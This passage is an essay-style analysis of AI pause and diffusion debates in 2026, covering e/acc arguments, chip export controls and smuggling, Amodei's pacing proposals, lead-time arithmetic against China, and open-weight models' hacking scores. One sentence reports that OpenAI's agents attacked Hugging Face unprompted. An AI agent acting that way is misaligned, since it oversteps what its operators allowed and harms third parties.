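The e/acc founders Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) derived the movement's outlook from thermodynamics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They started from the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter tends to rearrange itself to extract energy from its surroundings, and treated life as a product of that process. Verdon, who wrote as Beff Jezos, measures a civilisation's progress by how much energy it captures and uses. Even if the physics is right, it does not determine who should own powerful AI.

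Their politics were clearer in a Twitter discussion with Andreessen on 3 March 2023, almost three weeks before the pause letter. In the transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, bayeslord recalls being unsettled by a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and sums up its recommendation as a world government with global surveillance and predictive policing. Meta's LLaMA weights had just leaked, and Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, called the leak "amazing" and AI "inherently uncontrollable".

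Bayeslord made a more careful argument for spreading models, called "alpha dissipation", after the traders' term for an edge over the market. If a few powerful systems are available only through company services while everyone else's technology stays weak, a criminal who builds a similar system gains a huge advantage. If capable models spread early, banks, hospitals and ordinary users adapt, and the advantage shrinks. This reverses the criminal version of the objection, because the danger comes from victims having had no chance to prepare.

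Not all of these critics thought AI was uncontrollable. Bayeslord called possible limits on GPUs and licences for training a "massive risk", because chips are so hard to make that the supply chain can break anywhere. Verdon imagined "a very dark future" in which Nvidia sold chips only to approved organisations. Both assumed that such controls could work, and objected mainly to the people who would be in charge of them.

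### Verdon on unequal power

By December 2024 Verdon was arguing for a "Second Amendment for AI", which he discussed in *Guillaume Verdon*, an interview with Reason. The Second Amendment to the American constitution protects the right to bear arms, and Verdon wants a similar right to computing power so that no government or company can have it all. In June 2026 he said on Manifold, physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, that not everyone needs a supercomputer in the basement, but the gap in computing power should be smaller.

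He told Hsu that the greatest danger was "a huge gap in capabilities", because a company or country with far better AI could predict what its rivals would do and so control them. He also thought that competition between great powers could lead to large wars if each had a single dominant AI. He wants AI capabilities to be spread widely instead, and he called open source an imperfect but useful way to achieve this.

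Hsu argued that a ban would have to cover the whole world, because any country left out would pull ahead, and that only a world government could enforce it. Whoever ran that government would then control everyone else. Verdon agreed, and described the result as *1984* with AI. But this conclusion assumes that the enforcers would have powerful AI of their own. Yudkowsky's ban would also apply to them, denying them the systems Verdon fears most, although they would still need great power to police everyone else.

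Near the end, another interviewer asked whether, if the United States paused, Verdon would want China to pause too. He didn't state a preference, but said he expected both countries to break any agreement in secret because there was "too much upside". The risk of secret violations is a reason to insist on inspections, and he didn't explain why inspections would fail. But his prediction should trouble anyone who supports a pause without them. If he is right, the public would get no new models while secret government programmes carried on, and the gap in power between governments and the public would widen.

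They spoke only days after the June 2026 order against Anthropic. Verdon saw the order as proof that centralisation had "backfired", because Anthropic had concentrated on building the most powerful AI and then lost control of it to the government. He thought this would not have happened if OpenAI and xAI had had models as good as Mythos. Perhaps Anthropic's lead did make it an easier target, but officials can send orders to three companies almost as easily as to one. Verdon also mostly blamed Anthropic for the order, even though it came from an administration whose AI policy he had just praised.

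### What diffusion would have to achieve

Verdon admits that AI involves a "cat and mouse game" between attack and defence, and agreed when an interviewer summed up his answer as "a good guy with a good AI". But giving both sides the same model helps only if defenders can act on what it finds as fast as attackers can. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find the flaws, write patches and get customers to install them. Microsoft had early access to Mythos and still could not keep up. A small hospital would do worse, and the first people to download a new model could attack the hospital long before it adapted in the way bayeslord hopes.

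Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, debated Verdon about steering AI in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Buterin also fears concentrated power, but since 2023 he has argued for speeding up defensive technologies in particular, an approach he calls "d/acc". It does not assume that defence will keep pace by itself, but it requires deciding which technologies should come first, which is the kind of steering that e/acc distrusts.

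Unequal computing power is a further difficulty. Verdon said on Hsu's podcast that a civilisation's total intelligence is the power it uses multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each watt. The same calculation applies to companies. If two companies download the same model, they get equally good answers from each machine, but one with 10,000 times as much hardware can run 10,000 times as many copies. More efficient chips, which Verdon's company Extropic is developing, would not change that ratio if both companies could buy them, but they might give the smaller company enough intelligence for its own needs.

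In 2023, e/acc co-founder Verdon conceded that organisations with massive supercomputers would have the advantage "for now", and his co-founder bayeslord expected AI to become more centralised if bigger models kept getting better, which they did. Publishing weights weakens a developer's control over who may use a model, but the owners of the largest data centres can still run it on a scale that nobody else can afford.

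## The evidence on enforcement, rivals, open models and who gains

The scarcity of large data centres limits what diffusion can achieve, but it also makes a ban on training easier to enforce.

### Files and data centres

Andreessen's description of AI as "math and code" fits open-weight models already released, which no ban could recall. But it poorly describes training a new frontier model, which takes many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months.

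Developers seldom publish what a training run costs. In early 2025 Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (a figure readers discussed under *dario amodei on deepseek and export controls*). The best public evidence for late 2026 is indirect. Anthropic's securities filing that November disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune (November 2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Much of that will be spent on serving customers over several years, so it doesn't show what one model costs. But even a hundredth of the total, about $9 billion, is more than almost any criminal group could raise.

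States can raise the money, but they are limited by their supply of chips. When DeepSeek's success made some people doubt this, Amodei told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies would stay near the frontier only if they could get far more chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and these export controls are the closest thing to a test of whether an AI ban could be enforced.

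Smugglers are getting chips past the controls. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had never acknowledged this before. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Senators pressed him about sales to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Lawmakers also worry that Chinese companies rent computing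 power abroad, which requires no smuggling.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre in Memphis the same year with 100,000 chips. So the smuggling was large enough to supply a serious AI laboratory, if someone could gather the chips in one place. But it was too small to make the controls pointless, since people would be unlikely to risk smuggling chips if they were plentiful in China.

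Export controls are also harder to enforce than a domestic ban on training. They are meant to keep chips out of a country whose government wants them, whereas American courts have direct authority over American labs, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic took effect at once. Under a joint halt, Beijing would have agreed to help with enforcement. Smuggling would still make the halt harder to verify, because inspectors who don't know how many chips have entered a country can't tell whether they have seen all of its data centres.

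### The proposal to pace the frontier

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July without anyone asking them to. He thinks researchers in 2023 would not have known what to do with extra time, because the models were too weak to show the faults that matter now. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

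His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and take the difficulty of verifying it seriously.

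In the essay, Amodei also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres. In response to these requests, China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*), and its foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

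These replies are weak evidence that China would keep racing during a joint halt, because Amodei had asked it to accept a permanent disadvantage as well as a slower pace. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Stan, objected to exactly this. China's minister of state security had recently called for the country to build up its system for managing AI risks faster. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But a hotline would demand much less of China than letting foreigners inspect its data centres, and Beijing has not offered to stop any of its AI development.

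Donald Trump also saw little need to restrain AI. Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he blamed "negative forces" for the warnings and wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins". The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, predicted that the US would lose the AI race to China if Congress regulated hastily, as Duster (2026) reported in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*.

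Johnson's prediction treats all regulation as though it were a halt. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* instead estimates that the safety rules actually proposed would cost developers perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, which would reduce a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. The estimate is rough, and the tenfold advantage depends partly on leaky chip controls, but the cost of the rules could be several times higher without changing the conclusion.

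On 29 September Trump got six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, to sign a one-page safety accord that he called "morally binding". The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but it leaves the companies to police themselves (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### Amodei's condition

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (late November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing in part that authoritarian states must not build it first. He proposed legislation to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and to limit how fast AI can improve its successors.

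A week later he made an exception for a freeze that is global, verifiable and includes China, though he opposes a pause by Anthropic or the United States alone (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). He put the chances of China joining at "very low" and added "but we should try" (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*). He thinks a general slowdown is more realistic, with democracies regulating their own companies and restricting China's access to technology, while the Chinese Communist Party holds AI back because it fears for its own power.

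That is nearly the same condition the pause letter set. It means the best-known advocate of slowing down now accepts the rogue-actor objection as it applies to rival states, which is that a pause would favour them, at least if only one country pauses.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes reversing the order. The United States would pause AI research first, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Whether that is reckless depends on how much of its lead the United States would lose during the pause.

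### What a six-month pause would cost

The calculation needs an estimate of the lead. Epoch AI's *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023* (January 2026) found that the gap had varied between four and fourteen months. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the same range can be used for them. The range is only a rough guide to late 2026. Castillo and Chan report that Chinese models already match American ones on some measures, while the American labs have stronger unreleased models.

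Suppose every American lab stops for six months and Chinese labs do not. If the Chinese labs keep their present speed, the American lead shrinks by six months. But some of their progress comes from copying American labs. They train on American models' answers (distillation), read American research and imitate products that American labs have shown to be possible. If half their progress came from copying and the pause ended all of it, the lead would shrink by only three months. The half is an illustration, because nobody has measured the true share.

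| Lead before the pause | After six months, rivals at full speed | After six months, rivals at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Rivals lead by 2 months | US leads by 1 month |
| 7 months | US leads by 1 month | US leads by 4 months |
| 14 months | US leads by 8 months | US leads by 11 months |

A pause shortens a lead by the length of the pause multiplied by the rivals' speed. If the lead is seven months, rivals at full speed catch up after seven months, and rivals at half speed catch up after fourteen.

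The half-speed column probably understates how much rivals would gain during the pause. A lab seven months behind still has seven months' worth of American models to copy, so it would slow down mainly when it tried to pass them. If the original lead were four months, rivals might catch up at full speed in four months, then pull one month ahead at half speed in the remaining two.

Chinese labs might even speed up during the pause. Amodei says that AI has been improving much faster since the summer because it now helps to build its successors. If Chinese labs reached that stage during the pause and worked 50% faster, a lab that started seven months behind would be two months ahead when the pause ended. But a pause on large training runs would still let American researchers work on safety and better methods, so they could catch up somewhat when training resumed.

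On average figures, American labs therefore seem able to pause briefly without losing their lead, though the margin is thin. Anthropic has put off training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, and is testing a 14-day wait before a new model may help to develop the next one, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*. If every American lab did the same, a seven-month lead would shrink to about five and a half months. But Anthropic acted alone, so its main risk is losing ground to OpenAI.

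A longer pause, such as the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, would use up the whole average lead over rivals unless they slowed a great deal. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, and concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary.

### Open models and hackers

The effect of open weights on security depends on whether attackers or defenders make better use of them. In October 2026, the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent.

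Without the filter, the new model would have scored 57.5 points higher than the old one. The filter reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Most hacking ability seems to come with general programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. Once the weights are public, someone can train the model on the missing material at a tiny fraction of the original training cost.

This weakens the case that filtering their data can make open models safe. As far as a test can show, it also weakens LeCun's view that people exaggerate the danger from hackers. The score more than doubled in one generation, although a high score does not mean that a model can break into a well-defended bank.

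Defenders get the same model as attackers, and a model that can find a flaw can help to fix it. Defenders can also run it on their own machines without sending private code to another company. Small organisations that Anthropic would never have invited to try Mythos can use Kimi the day it comes out, which is what Verdon wants from diffusion. But attackers can use it that day too, so defenders get no head start like the one Microsoft had. That favours attackers at first if the model is more capable than those already public.

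Moonshot's decision is also relevant to the question of rivals. The Chinese company made its model somewhat less capable for the sake of safety, apparently without a treaty requiring it to. But it did not slow down, and it published the result.

American companies have been adopting such models quickly. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees reported that start-ups and large companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are good, cheap and easy to adapt. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the chairmen's examples. The chairmen consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

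Opponents of restrictions can cite the report as a sign that limits on American open models would send more customers to Chinese ones. The chairmen want the country to build up American open models. Supporters of restrictions can point out that the chairmen also want to bar Chinese models from federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure. Such a ban would bind only companies that obey the law, but it would serve its purpose even if criminals ignored it, because it is meant to keep those companies from becoming dependent on a rival's technology.

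### Who backed the slowdown, and what they own

The September proposal came from a market leader, and other leaders welcomed it. Day (2026) reported in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that leaders at Google also supported a coordinated slowdown. Trump and his allies dismissed the warnings as exaggerated or self-serving, and LeCun repeated his charge that Amodei wanted to shut out competitors.

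This looks much like the cartel that Andreessen predicted in 2023. But the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that regulatory capture does not explain a call for a pause. A pause on frontier training stops the incumbent's next product and lets smaller companies that have not reached the frontier catch up, which makes a monopoly harder to build.

The best reply is that companies in an expensive race can gain by slowing down together. Each spends heavily on new models because the others do. If all spent less, they could go on selling their existing models and keep more of the money, much as a cartel profits when its members agree to produce less. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also concedes that some of the coordination would raise legal problems, as one would expect when competitors agree on how fast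 to improve their products.

Amodei did not ask for a pause in September either. Companies without Anthropic's revenue would find embedded evaluators and audits harder to afford. By December he also favoured limits on distillation, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), which would mainly affect companies that copy the leaders, including makers of open models. Tabarrok's point is therefore a better defence against the charge of capture for the pause letter than for Amodei's plan.

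Anthropic delayed a model before any law bound its competitors, which is some evidence of sincerity. A company that only wanted protection would have waited for the law. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is unconvinced that sincerity is enough, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Amodei, called for the race to slow. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf wants government regulators who can punish companies, because that power backs the bank supervisors on whom Amodei modelled the embedded evaluators.

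According to Basu, Anthropic's draft prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company went public on 19 November. OpenAI postponed its share sale, saying it wanted to be able to make safety decisions with confidence, but was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Musk's SpaceX owns xAI. Nvidia sells chips to nearly all of these companies and would earn more if it could sell its best ones freely in China.

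The objectors also have money at stake. Andreessen's firm has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral, a French company that publishes many of its models' weights. A rule that favoured large labs would not necessarily hurt the firm, but a halt that held back all three companies would. LeCun has left Meta, and his own company is betting on an alternative to large language models. A cap on training language models might help him by sending investors his way, but the regulation of research that he opposes could apply to his own laboratory. Verdon's "Second Amendment" for computing power would give his chip company, Extropic, many potential customers.
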